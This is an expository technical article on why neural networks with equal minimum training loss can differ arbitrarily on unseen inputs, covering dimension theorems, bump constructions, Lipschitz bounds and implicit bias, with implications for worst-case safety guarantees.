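# Minimum-loss networks that differ off the training data, and what this means for worst-case outputs

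## What training settles and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, and computes an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. A training procedure starts with random parameter values and changes them in many small steps, each meant to bring the network's outputs on a set of training examples closer to the outputs the developers want. After training, the developers know a good deal about how the network behaves on those examples, but much less about how it behaves on the new inputs it will receive in use.

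Many parameter settings can do equally well on the training examples and still give different outputs on other inputs. This makes it hard to claim that a network will never produce a dangerous output. Success in training is the most readily available evidence, but how well it supports that claim depends on how much two equally successful networks can differ.

The training loss is the number that training reduces. It measures how far the outputs on the training examples are from their targets. Cooper (2020), in *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, writes it in the common squared form,

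L(p) = Σ (f_p(x_i) − y_i)²,

where p is the full list of parameters, f_p is the function that the network computes with them, and the sum runs over all training inputs x_i and their targets y_i. A network interpolates the data if this sum is zero, so that it fits every example exactly. The minimum-loss set contains all parameter settings that reach the lowest training loss, or that come within a stated tolerance of it.

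The size of that set depends on the number of equations and unknowns. With N examples and q numbers in each target, an exact fit must satisfy qN equations in D parameters. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) shows that for smooth networks and almost every dataset, the set of exact fits is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension D − qN. If a network with a million parameters can exactly fit ten thousand one-number targets, those fits form a surface of 990,000 dimensions. Such a network is over-parametrised, meaning it has more adjustable parameters than constraints from the training examples. Where training ends up on the surface depends partly on the random seed, which fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data.

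### Two weights and two examples

A network with two weights is enough to show the difficulty. Let it output w1·x1 + w2·x2, and train it on the input (1, 0) with target 2 and the input (2, 0) with target 4. The training loss is

(w1 − 2)² + (2·w1 − 4)² = 5·(w1 − 2)².

The training loss does not depend on the weight w2, because x2 is zero in both examples. The loss is zero only when w1 = 2, but w2 can take any value. The minimum-loss set is therefore a line in the plane of the two weights, and w2 is a flat direction, meaning that the training loss hardly changes along it (here it does not change at all).

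For the input (1, 1), the output is 2 + w2, which is 2 when w2 = 0, 1002 when w2 = 1000, and −998 when w2 = −1000. All three networks fit the training data perfectly, and no limit on the output at (1, 1) holds for every network that does.

An off-data input is any input that is not a training example, especially one unlike all of them. Training still settles the output for some off-data inputs. For example, every network on the line outputs 6 at (3, 0). Distance from the training examples doesn't reliably show whether an output is settled. The input (1000, 0) is far from both examples, yet its output is settled. The output at (1, 0.001), which is very close to one of the examples, is 2 + 0.001·w2 and can still be any number. An output is left open when the input changes in a way not found in the training examples. Even when all the networks on the line agree, they can be wrong, as they would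 be if the right output at (3, 0) were 7.

The example has as many training examples as weights, so the formula D − qN gives a single point, but the solutions form a line. The formula fails because the second example is the first one doubled and adds no constraint. If its input were (2, 0.1) and its target still 4, w2 would have to be 0. The phrase "almost every dataset" in the theorem excludes exact coincidences like this, but real data contain many near-repeats, so the definition of over-parametrisation used here counts constraints rather than examples.

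Any actual training run ends with one value of w2, which depends on the starting values and the training procedure, not on the two examples. *Identity Crisis* (2019) describes a similar case, a one-layer network whose training problem has infinitely many solutions. Gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly stepping downhill on the loss, reaches one of them. A procedure's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some members of the minimum-loss set rather than others, even though the loss doesn't favour them.

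### When a difference in parameters matters

A large minimum-loss set is not yet a reason for concern, because different parameters can compute the same function. Most networks have hidden units, which compute intermediate values between input and output. A layer of them contributes a sum,

Σ a_j · σ(w_j·x + b_j),

where w_j and b_j are the weights into unit j, a_j the weights out of it, and σ a fixed function. One common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. As *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out, putting the units in another order gives a different list of parameters and leaves the sum as it was. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 orderings, all with the same output on every possible input.

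Some of this redundancy is continuous. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged, so flat directions can be as harmless as reorderings. For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs u·v·x and has learned from the single example 1 → 2. Every pair with u·v = 2 gives zero loss, and these pairs form curves in the plane, but they all compute 2x. The two-weight network above also has a one-dimensional minimum-loss set, yet across that set the output at some inputs can be anything. So neither the dimension of the set nor the number of flat directions measures how far outputs can range.

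There are three separate questions about two parameter settings: whether they differ, whether they compute different functions, and whether those functions differ on inputs that matter. Swapping hidden units changes the parameters but not the function, while changing w2 changes the function only on inputs outside the training data. In their survey of such transformations, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) similarly distinguish parameter changes that preserve the output on every input, those that preserve it only on a particular batch of data, and those that preserve only its average over one distribution of inputs. The last condition is weak, because a network whose output is 1 too high on half of its inputs and 1 too low on the other half has the same average output as a network that is always right. Zhao and colleagues note that networks related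 in this way should perform similarly on data from that distribution, but that there is no such assurance for data from another.

Whether an input matters is a question about the network's use, and no inspection of its parameters can answer it. Suppose that x2 records a fault in a machine, and that the fault never occurred while engineers were collecting the training data. If it cannot occur in use either, the freedom in w2 is harmless. If it can, the output at (1, 1) is the network's response to the fault, and training has left that response open. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, make the same point about sets of equally good models (the "Rashomon set" in that literature): such sets matter only where choosing another member changes a real outcome. Their definition has two parts. Models h1 and h2 exhibit multiplicity if

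δ_P(h1, h2) ≤ ε_P for every chosen measure of performance P, and δ_M(h1, h2) > ε_M for some other measure M,

where each δ is a difference between the two models and each ε a threshold that the analyst picks. In the two-weight case the difference in training loss is zero and the difference in output at (1, 1) is the gap between the two values of w2. The random seed is their standard example of an arbitrary choice, since developers can usually learn its effect on the model only after training.

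### Average error and the worst output

Besides training loss, developers measure the average error on a test sample, a set of inputs that they kept out of training. This catches networks that have merely memorised their training examples. But a test sample usually comes from the same source as the training data. If x2 is always zero in the test sample too, every w2 gets the same test score.

Rare inputs are hardly better covered. Suppose that one input in a million has x2 = 1, that the right output for (1, 1) is 2, and that training has left w2 at 100. The network is then off by 100 on every such input, which adds only 0.0001 to its average error. A test sample of a thousand inputs has about one chance in a thousand of including one. In general, if the average error is m, the error can be as large as m/p on an input that occurs with probability p, and can be any size on an input that the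 test distribution never produces.

The worst-case output is the most harmful or most mistaken output over a stated set of inputs, however rare the input. Here, a guarantee is a statement that outputs stay within a limit on every input in a stated set, or that they fail to do so with at most a stated probability. Many uses, such as film recommendation, need only good average performance. Safety claims often need a guarantee, because a single failure may do more harm than many successes can offset, and because people who want a harmful output will look for the input that produces it.

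Deployment at scale adds to the risk of bad worst-case outputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluations of language models typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models answer billions a day. They distinguish between the fraction of queries that bring out a behaviour with probability above some threshold and the "worst-query risk", which is the highest probability of that behaviour for any of the n queries. The fraction can stay the same as n grows while the worst-query risk rises. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note that at a million queries a day, a failure with probability one in a million happens about once a day on average.

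Language models complicate the idea of a worst output further because they usually choose their answers at random. The same query can get many safe answers before it gets a harmful one, so a tester can try an input that sometimes produces harmful answers and not see any. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. When Olmo-3-7B, an open model, produced one answer to each request by always taking the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 0.3% of them. When it produced 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9% of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure rose from 1.6% to 74.0%.

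These are estimates, not guarantees over every input. Jones and colleagues, for example, assume in their forecasts that test queries and deployed queries come from the same distribution, which stops being true once users change their habits or an attacker starts searching for inputs that cause bad outputs.

Models can also agree on a worst-case output. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that dangerous errors clustered in a small group of questions, and that on the worst of these, many models picked the same harmful answer. Several questions had high-risk error rates above 60% even when averaged over six ways of deploying the models. Comparing models can reveal outputs that training left open, but it will not reveal a mistake they all share, such as the output of 6 at (3, 0), where the right answer is 7.

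### Networks that do not reach zero loss

Exact fits are common in theory and in experiments with small datasets, but large language models, the networks behind chatbots, usually do not reach zero loss. Cooper wrote in 2020 that most networks in practical use were over-parametrised, but these models have fewer parameters than training targets. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens (words or pieces of words), and a smaller model with 284 billion parameters and 32 trillion tokens. Each token is a target to predict, so the targets outnumber the parameters by about 20 to 1 in the larger model and by more than 110 to 1 in the smaller. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) accordingly places language modelling in the under-parametrised regime.

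Measurements of memory support the same conclusion. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can lower its loss only by memorising them. The models memorised small datasets completely, but on larger ones they stored no more than about 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues also mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold less than 4 gigabytes. This extrapolates from models of at most 20 million parameters, but the training data is nearly two thousand times larger than the estimated capacity.

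Text is also inherently unpredictable, because the same opening words can continue in several ways. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split a language model's loss into a reducible part and an irreducible part that no model can remove. They estimate the irreducible part at 0.317 nats per byte (about 0.46 bits) for recent web text, with a plausible range of 0.26 to 0.33 nats. This limit applies to new text. A network with enough capacity could go below it on its own training data by memorising that data.

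Even when the lowest possible loss is above zero, different parameters can reach it. Suppose the two-weight network is trained on the input (1, 0) twice, once with target 2 and once with target 4. Its lowest loss is 2, reached when w1 = 3, and w2 can still take any value.

A unique exact minimum doesn't help much either. Adding a third example to the original two, with input (1, 0.01) and target 2, leaves w1 = 2 and w2 = 0 as the only weights with zero loss. But with w1 at 2 the loss is 0.0001·w2², so any w2 between −10 and 10 keeps it at or below 0.01, while the output at (1, 1) ranges from −8 to 12. Training stops near a minimum, seldom exactly on it, so the relevant set for a large language model is all models with nearly equal loss. Any statement about that set depends on the loss tolerance, which must be stated.

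Networks with nearly equal loss can still differ in practice. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that language models that differ only in their random seed disagree in their predictions, and that the disagreement shrinks slowly as models grow. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models of the same family and size that differed in one training setting, the strength of a penalty on large weights. Some reached similar loss on held-out text but performed differently on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning often uses thousands of examples on a network with billions of parameters, so even a large language model is over-parametrised again at that stage.

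## Proofs about the set of minimum-loss networks

Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved the dimension formula that the previous section used. The theorem holds for any architecture whose outputs change smoothly with its parameters. In practice this means a smooth activation, which is the fixed function σ that the hidden units apply. The training inputs must all be different, and the network must have more parameters than examples. With d parameters, n examples and b numbers in each target, the parameter settings with zero training loss generically form a smooth surface of dimension

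d − bn,

possibly empty. This is D − qN in Cooper's later notation. "Generically" means that the statement may hold only after an arbitrarily small change to the data.

### Why the dimension is d − bn

Each number in each target gives one equation, f_p(x_i) = y_i, in the d unknown parameters. One equation normally removes one dimension, just as x² + y² + z² = 1 defines a two-dimensional sphere in three-dimensional space. A second equation defines another surface, and the two surfaces normally intersect in a set with one dimension fewer. So bn equations normally leave d − bn dimensions.

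A network with one input, 100 hidden units and one output has 100 weights into the hidden units, 100 hidden-unit biases, 100 weights out of the hidden units and one output bias, for a total of 301 parameters. Twenty examples give 20 equations, so the exact fits form a surface of 281 dimensions. Twenty more examples would reduce this to 261.

The count fails when surfaces coincide or touch without crossing, and the main work of the proof is to show that this is exceptional. Cooper collects the errors on all the examples into one list,

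H(p) = (f_p(x_1) − y_1, ..., f_p(x_n) − y_n),

so that the zero-loss set is the set where H(p) is a list of zeros. The count can go wrong only at parameter settings where small parameter changes cannot adjust the errors independently of one another. Sard's theorem, a standard result in analysis, implies that the lists H(p) produced at such settings fill zero volume among all possible lists. If the list of zeros happens to be one of them, moving the targets by an arbitrarily small amount avoids the problem.

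In the two-weight network of the previous section, the second example was the first one doubled. If we raise the second example's target from 4 to 4.01, this is no longer true. The first example then requires w1 = 2 and the second requires w1 = 2.005, so no choice of weights fits both exactly. The theorem covers this case because it describes the set of exact fits as "possibly empty".

Cooper also shows that, where the equations are independent, the loss near the surface curves upwards in n directions (for one output) and has zero curvature in the other d − n. For the 301-parameter network, the loss curves upwards in 20 directions and has zero curvature in the other 281.

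### When exact fits exist

A formula for the dimension of the set of exact fits is useful only if exact fits exist. For feedforward networks, in which each layer passes its values only to later layers, Cooper shows that they exist once the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. The proof covers ReLU and similar activations, which are zero for negative inputs and increase for positive ones. It constructs a fit by projecting the inputs onto a line on which no two examples coincide, then setting the units' thresholds so that the first unit responds to every example, the second to all but the first example, and so on. Each output weight then follows from the ones before it.

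Suppose the inputs are 0, 1 and 2, with targets 5, 3 and 4. The three units are ReLU(x + 0.5), ReLU(x − 0.5) and ReLU(x − 1.5). At x = 0 only the first unit is nonzero, with value 0.5, so its output weight must be 10. At x = 1 the first unit contributes 15 and the target is 3, so the second unit must contribute −12. Its value there is 0.5, so its weight must be −24. Likewise, at x = 2 the third unit's weight must be 30. The training loss is now zero, but beyond x = 1.5 the output rises with slope 16. It is 20 at x = 3 and 132 at x = 10, although no target is above 5.

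One hidden unit per example is enough for an exact fit, but probably more than necessary, since Cooper expects exact fits at much smaller widths. Constantinescu and Popescu (2024), in *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks*, prove that feedforward networks can fit any finite dataset with distinct inputs as long as the activation is regular enough to integrate and is not a straight line. If the activation is a polynomial, the network must also be deep enough. With one input and one hidden layer, units that square their input can produce only parabolas, which cannot pass through 20 arbitrary points. Each further layer of squaring doubles the degree, so five layers reach degree 32, which is high enough.

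Constantinescu and Popescu also give a practical way to find an exact fit. The method fixes the weights into the hidden units at random values, then finds the output weights by linear regression. The number of hidden units it needs grows in proportion to n·log n.

In *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*, Chen and Moore (2025) construct deep networks that fit their training data exactly, again without gradient descent. Their conditions are more restrictive. Each input must contain more numbers than there are examples, and every hidden layer must be as wide as the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the theorem covers at most 150,527 such images. Chen and Moore note that linear regression, with no hidden layers, can also fit typical data of this kind.

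Their construction shows how little zero loss can determine about a deep network. For one class of activations resembling ReLU, it starts with any full-rank weight matrices (ones that do not collapse any dimension) for the layers between the first and the last. It then chooses the biases and the weights of the first and last layers to make the loss zero. Some networks, such as large language models in their main training, have fewer parameters than equations. Chen and Moore note that these networks cannot in general fit generic data exactly, though deep ones can when the data fall into tight enough clusters.

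### How much of the set is symmetry

In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) work out how much of the zero-loss set consists of parameter settings that compute the same function, for networks with one hidden layer. They start from the smallest network that reaches zero loss, assume that its solution is unique apart from the order of its units, and then add units. An extra unit can duplicate an existing one, with the original outgoing weight split between them. If that weight is 6, the two copies can have 2 and 4, or 1,006 and −1,000. The extra unit can also have an outgoing weight of zero, and then its incoming weights can be anything.

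Each arrangement gives a flat piece of the zero-loss set. With three necessary units and one extra, there are 60 such pieces. They are all joined together, and every network in them computes the same function.

Şimşek and colleagues prove that the zero-loss set contains no other networks if the activation is smooth and satisfies a further technical condition, and if the training data cover every possible input. To illustrate the result, they trained 50 networks with ten hidden units each on data generated by a network with four. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 hidden units across these networks was either a copy of one of the original four or part of a group whose outgoing weights cancelled. The zero-loss set in this case is large, but all its members give the same output on every input.

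Real training sets are finite, and for them symmetry cannot account for all the differences between minimum-loss networks. Suppose that the 301-parameter network has ReLU units. ReLU has a corner at zero, so Cooper's theorem does not apply directly, but the same dimension count holds near a typical exact fit, where no unit switches on exactly at an example. Rescaling the weights into and out of each unit, which leaves the function unchanged, uses 100 of the 281 dimensions. Moving along the other 181 changes the function. Because the loss stays at zero, the outputs at the 20 examples stay the same, and the function changes only at other inputs.

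### Exact fits that differ without limit

The last layer of the network shows how far apart the outputs can be, which the number of dimensions does not determine. If we fix everything except the output weights and the output bias, each input produces a list of 101 numbers (the 100 hidden values and a constant 1 for the bias), and the output is a weighted sum of them. Twenty examples impose 20 linear equations on the 101 weights. If these equations have a solution, their solutions form a flat space of at least 81 dimensions that extends to infinity. Cooper proves a more general version for smooth activations and networks that are wider than the number of examples. With n examples, b outputs and m units in the last hidden layer, every point where the loss has zero slope lies in a flat space of at least (m + 1 − n)·b dimensions on which the loss is constant.

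A new input also has a list of 101 numbers. If that list is a weighted sum of the examples' lists, all these solutions give the same output for the new input. Otherwise, the weights can move in some direction that keeps the outputs at the 20 examples the same but changes the output at the new input at a constant rate, so moving them far enough can produce any output there. This is why the example (1, 0) determines the two-weight network's output at (3, 0), which is a multiple of (1, 0), but not at (1, 1).

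With ReLU units it is easy to confine the change to a chosen range of inputs. Let the training data be x = 0, 1 and 2, each with target 0, and start from a network that outputs 0 everywhere. Then use three spare hidden units to add

H·[ReLU(x − 3) − 2·ReLU(x − 3.5) + ReLU(x − 4)].

This term is zero up to x = 3, goes in a straight line to H/2 at x = 3.5, and returns to zero at x = 4. It stays at zero after that because its three parts cancel. The training loss is zero for every value of H, but the output at x = 3.5 is H/2, which is 1,000 when H = 2,000 and −1,000,000 when H = −2,000,000.

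A developer might reply that 3.5 lies outside the range of the data, and that nobody should trust the network there. But the same construction works between the examples. Take a bump of width 0.001 centred on x = 0.5,

K·[ReLU(x − 0.4995) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.5005)].

Its peak is 0.0005·K, so K = 2,000,000 gives an output of 1,000 where the right answer is presumably 0. Suppose the developer tests the network on 1,000 points drawn uniformly at random from the interval from 0 to 2. Each point misses the bump with probability 1 − 0.001/2 = 0.9995, and the probability that all of them miss is

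0.9995^1000 ≈ 0.61.

In about 61% of such tests, the developer would measure an error of exactly zero, even though the true average error over the interval is 0.25 and the worst error is 1,000. Making the bump taller does not make it easier to find. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the developer needs about 6,000 points, or about 600,000 if the bump is a hundred times narrower.

Adding the 1,000 test points to the training data would not rule out such networks. Together with the original three examples, they would divide the interval into 1,002 gaps, the largest at least 0.0019 wide. A bump of width 0.001 fits inside that gap, if the network has three units left after fitting the larger dataset. When a network has many inputs, random testing is almost certain to miss the bad region. With ten inputs, for example, a region that covers one part in 2,000 of each input's range takes up about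 one part in 10³³ of the input space.

### Good and bad minima in the same architecture

A network can also fit every example and be wrong almost everywhere else, not just in the bump. In *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime*, first posted in 2019 as *Global Minima of DNNs: The Plenty Pantry*, Mücke and Steinwart (2025) prove that sufficiently large ReLU networks have both good and bad zero-loss settings. The good ones are consistent, meaning their average error on new inputs approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. The bad ones fail as badly as possible. For n examples with k numbers per input, two hidden layers with at least 4kn and 2n units are enough. For 20 examples with two numbers per input, that means 160 and 40 units.

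The good networks start from a histogram, which divides the input space into cells and predicts the average target in each. Because the targets within a cell usually vary, the histogram does not fit them exactly. The construction then puts a tiny box around each example and changes the output inside the box to match the target. The boxes can be so small that they hardly affect the average error. But adding the same boxes to a terrible predictor also brings its training loss to zero. Since both networks match every target, the training data give no reason to choose one over the other.

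Minimum-loss networks also cover a continuous range between the extremes. If g and h both fit the examples exactly, so does 0.3·g + 0.7·h, or any other mixture whose weights sum to 1, and a network wide enough to contain both can compute it. *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime* also describes efficient training algorithms for a single architecture that range in the same way, from consistent to the worst possible.

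Lin, Wang and Zhou (2021), in *Generalization Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization on Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Nets*, find both kinds of minimum even when the data contain no noise, so bad exact fits do not depend on mislabelled examples. Their bad networks also use small boxes, built from ReLU units. For each of the k input numbers, four units make a plateau that is 1 at the example's value and 0 a short distance away. The plateaus add up to k at the example and to at most k − 1 outside the box, where at least one of them is 0. A unit in the second layer subtracts k − 1 and applies ReLU, which leaves 1 at the example and 0 outside the box. Multiplying this output by the target fits the example. Each example uses 4k units in the first layer and one in the second, matching the theorem's minimum widths of 4kn and n for n examples.

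Such a network outputs zero nearly everywhere. Suppose it takes two numbers between −1 and 1 as input, and there are 100 training examples, each in its own box 0.002 wide. Together the boxes cover 0.01% of the input space. If the right answer is 5 everywhere, the network is right on all 100 examples and wrong by 5 on more than 99.99% of inputs. A handful of held-out inputs would expose this failure, whereas a network with the narrow bump would pass most tests that use a thousand held-out inputs.

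The good networks of Lin and colleagues satisfy a stronger condition than a low average error. For a smooth true function and a large enough network, they prove that some exact fits come within

C·N^(−r/k)

of the true function at every input in the cube, including the worst one. N measures the size of the network, r the smoothness of the true function, and C is a constant that does not depend on N. N must be large enough for the spacing of the examples, and it must be larger when two of them are close together. The bound improves slowly when there are many inputs. With r = 2 and k = 10, halving it takes a network 32 times as large.

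This is a worst-case guarantee, but only for networks that nobody could identify from the data alone. The error bound shrinks to zero as N grows, even if the dataset stays the same. No procedure that sees only the examples could achieve that, because many different smooth functions pass through the same points. But Lin and colleagues build the bad networks from the examples without using the true function.

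For noisy data, Lin and colleagues start with a smaller "teacher" network that predicts well but does not fit the examples exactly. They deepen and widen it into a "student" that fits every example exactly, noise included, and still predicts almost as well on average.

### Limiting the slope

To rise to 1,000 within a distance of 0.0005, the narrow bump must have a slope of 2,000,000. Limiting how fast the output can change therefore limits how high a bump of a given width can be. With such a limit, zero training loss provides a guarantee about worst-case outputs.

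The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest rate at which its output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose it is at most L. Let x be any input, and let x_i be the nearest training example, with target y_i. The network fits the example exactly, so f(x_i) = y_i, and therefore

|f(x) − y_i| = |f(x) − f(x_i)| ≤ L·‖x − x_i‖.

The output at x therefore differs from the nearest example's target by at most L times the distance to that example. If L = 10 and the examples are at 0, 1 and 2 with target 0, the output at x = 3.5 must be between −15 and 15, because the nearest example is 1.5 away. No tighter bound is possible from these facts alone, because the function 10·ReLU(x − 2) fits all three examples, has Lipschitz constant 10, and equals 15 at x = 3.5. The same limit on slope means that a bump of width 0.001 can be at most 0.005 high, whereas without the limit it could be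 arbitrarily high.

If the network doesn't fit the training data exactly, its error on the nearest example adds to the bound. A total squared loss of 0.01 allows an error of at most 0.1 on any one example, so the bound of 15 becomes 15.1. The argument therefore also applies to networks that reach a low loss but never zero.

The bound can also cover a whole set of inputs. Every point between 0 and 2 is within 0.5 of one of the three examples, so with L = 10 every output on that interval is within 5 of zero. This guarantee requires the examples to cover the set, and the number of examples needed grows quickly with the number of input dimensions. If every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, and distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, then putting every input within 0.1 of an example takes 5 examples in one dimension, 25 in two, and almost ten million in ten.

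A bounded output can still be wrong. If the true function has Lipschitz constant L* and the example's target is correct, the network's error at x is, by the same reasoning, at most (L + L*)·‖x − x_i‖. For L = 10, L* = 2 and a distance of 1.5, the error is at most 18. The developer can calculate L from the network, at least in principle, but has to assume a value for L*.

The training loss puts no upper limit on L. Every bump in this section leaves the loss at zero, and the steepest has a slope of two million. An upper limit has to come from the network's design, the training procedure, or a calculation on the finished parameters. A later section covers how small L can be for a network that fits its data.

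### Whether training reaches these networks

All these theorems concern which parameter settings exist. Even if a theorem proves that some network fits the training data exactly and gives terrible outputs on other inputs, training may never come near that network. *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra* (2023) cites Cooper's theorem and describes the question of which solution an optimisation algorithm reaches as an active area of research.

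Training may not reach the zero-loss set. Şimşek and colleagues trained networks on data from a four-unit network, starting from 50 random initial settings. Only a fraction of the runs with five hidden units reached a zero-loss minimum, but runs with 45 units did so consistently. Depth can also be an obstacle. Chen and Moore show that gradient descent in a deep network can enter regions where parameter changes no longer adjust the outputs on the training examples independently, and it may then fail to find exact fits that their construction produces directly.

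Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020) prove in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent* that gradient descent can get stuck when it trains networks with one hidden layer whose biases start at zero, a common default. If such a network has one input, every hidden unit starts with its corner at x = 0. In their illustration, 16 hidden units train on 300 examples, none with an input between −0.5 and 0.5. The corners stay between −0.2 and 0.2, so the network can fit only one straight line to the examples on the left and another to those on the right, even though the data curve. This network has far fewer parameters than examples, but Holzmüller and Steinwart prove that over-parametrised networks of the same type also fail to train properly on many datasets.

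They also judge the minima that Mücke and Steinwart constructed to be of more theoretical than practical interest, and note that the algorithm for finding them is not based on gradient descent. This objection is fair for ordinary training, but it is weaker when the question is what low training loss alone can guarantee, because one network that fits the training data exactly and behaves badly elsewhere is enough to refute such a guarantee.

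The dimension of the zero-loss set doesn't determine how common bad fits are either. In the bump example, H can be any real number, and there is no uniform distribution over all real numbers. "Most zero-loss networks" therefore has no meaning without a specified way of sampling them, as in the experiments in a later section.

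## Proofs about which network training selects and how it extends beyond the data

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how strongly the training loss depends on that weight. The training loss of the two-weight network does not depend on w2, so gradient descent never moves w2 from its random initial value. If w2 starts at 3, it stays at 3, and the output at (1, 1) is 5.

A small penalty on the size of the weights, known as weight decay, changes this. Suppose that training reduces

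5·(w1 − 2)² + 0.01·(w1² + w2²).

With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies w2 by 1 − 2·0.1·0.01 = 0.998, so w2 shrinks towards 0 from any starting value. The other weight settles at about 1.996 instead of 2, a small error in the fit that disappears as the penalty gets weaker. The output at (1, 1) ends up at about 2 for every seed, but slowly. A w2 that starts at 3 is still about 0.41 after 1,000 steps.

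The penalty makes the output predictable but not necessarily correct. With w2 at 0, the network ignores x2. If x2 records a fault in a machine, every seed now produces a network that ignores the fault.

### Exact fits closest to the starting values

The two-weight network is linear in its weights. For any such model, gradient descent on the squared loss with small enough steps reaches the exact fit closest to the initial weights. This is because each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights can't move in a direction perpendicular to all of those inputs. For example, a single training example with input (1, 1) and target 2 is fit exactly by any weights with w1 + w2 = 2. Gradient descent reaches (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0), and (2.5, −0.5) if it starts from (3, 0). For the input (1, 0), these two solutions output 1 and 2.5.

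Most networks are not linear in their parameters. But if a hidden layer is wide enough, a tiny change in each parameter can be enough to fit the data, and over such small changes the network behaves almost linearly. This is called the kernel regime, or the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, work out which function the rule then selects, for networks with one input and one hidden layer of n ReLU units. If f₀ is the function that the network computes before training, the trained network is close to the function g that fits the data and has the smallest value of

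∫ (1/ζ(x))·(g''(x) − f₀''(x))² dx.

The second derivative g'' measures how sharply g bends, and ζ depends on the distribution of the initial weights. The gap between the network and g shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many units. The theorem applies within the range of the training inputs, and only once a suitable straight line has been subtracted from the targets.

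Training adds to the initial function the correction that bends least. For some uniform distributions of initial weights, ζ is constant, and the correction is a cubic spline, a standard smooth curve through given points. For independent normal distributions with variance 1, bending counts 25 times as much at x = 2 as at x = 0. In both cases, a bump in the initial function between two training inputs remains after training, much as w2 keeps its starting value.

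Outside the kernel regime, the rule can fail. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs about small ReLU networks. In 2021, Vardi and Shamir used a counterexample with three training examples to show that no general rule of this kind exists, even for a single ReLU unit. They could prove only that, if training reaches an exact fit, the unit's final weights are at most twice as far from their starting values as the closest exact fit is. When all the training inputs are perpendicular to one another, however, the rule holds exactly.

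Lai and colleagues study the case in between, where inputs are random and each contains many more numbers than there are examples, which makes them nearly perpendicular. Suppose there are n examples, each with d independent numbers of variance 1. For networks with one or two units, the distance between gradient descent's solution and the smallest-weight exact fit is then of order √(n/d). With 100 examples and a million numbers per input, that is 0.01, up to a constant factor. The theorem requires d to exceed n² by a constant factor, so for colour images of 150,528 numbers each, it could cover fewer than 388 images.

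### Exact fits with the smallest weights

Weight penalties lead to a different selection. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes it completely for networks with one input, one output and one hidden layer. Among the networks that fit the data exactly, the paper selects those with the smallest sum of squared weights into and out of the hidden units. The sum doesn't include the biases or the coefficients of a straight line that the network can add to its output.

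This condition on weights amounts to a condition on slopes. A unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a puts a corner in the function, where the slope changes by |a·w|. The two weights can be rescaled without changing the corner, and their penalty ½(a² + w²) is smallest when they have equal size, when it equals |a·w|. The networks with the smallest weights therefore have the smallest total change of slope. The unbounded bump of the previous section changes the slope by H, 2H and H, so its penalty is 4H. With H = 2,000 that is 8,000, whereas the zero function fits the same data with a penalty of zero.

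Take four training examples with inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 and targets 0, 0, 1 and 3. Hanin's description then works as follows.

1. Join neighbouring points with straight lines. Their slopes here are 0, 1 and 2.
2. In the two outermost gaps, and everywhere beyond the data, the network follows the first and the last of these lines. At x = 10 the output is 3 + 2·7 = 17.
3. At each inner point, note whether the slope rises, falls or stays the same. Here it rises at x = 1 and again at x = 2.
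4. If the slope stays the same at a point, the network follows the joining lines on both sides of it. It also follows the joining line between two neighbours if the slope rises at one and falls at the other.
5. If the slope rises at both neighbours, the network can take any path between them that only bends upwards, stays on or below the joining line, and stays on or above the extensions of the lines on either side. If the slope falls at both, the same holds upside down.

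In the example, step 5 applies between x = 1 and x = 2, and at x = 1.5 a smallest-weight network can output anything from 0 to 0.5. Outside that gap, all the smallest-weight networks give the same output at each x.

None of them is ever steeper than the steepest joining line. If the targets are correct, that line is no steeper than the true function, so the training data now provide the upper limit on slope that zero training loss could not. Hanin derives a worst-case guarantee from this. If the true function has Lipschitz constant L and the m examples are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, every smallest-weight network is within

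2L/m

of the true function at every input in that interval. For L = 10 and 100 examples the error is at most 0.2. The guarantee holds for the whole set of smallest-weight networks, so a developer needn't know which of them training found.

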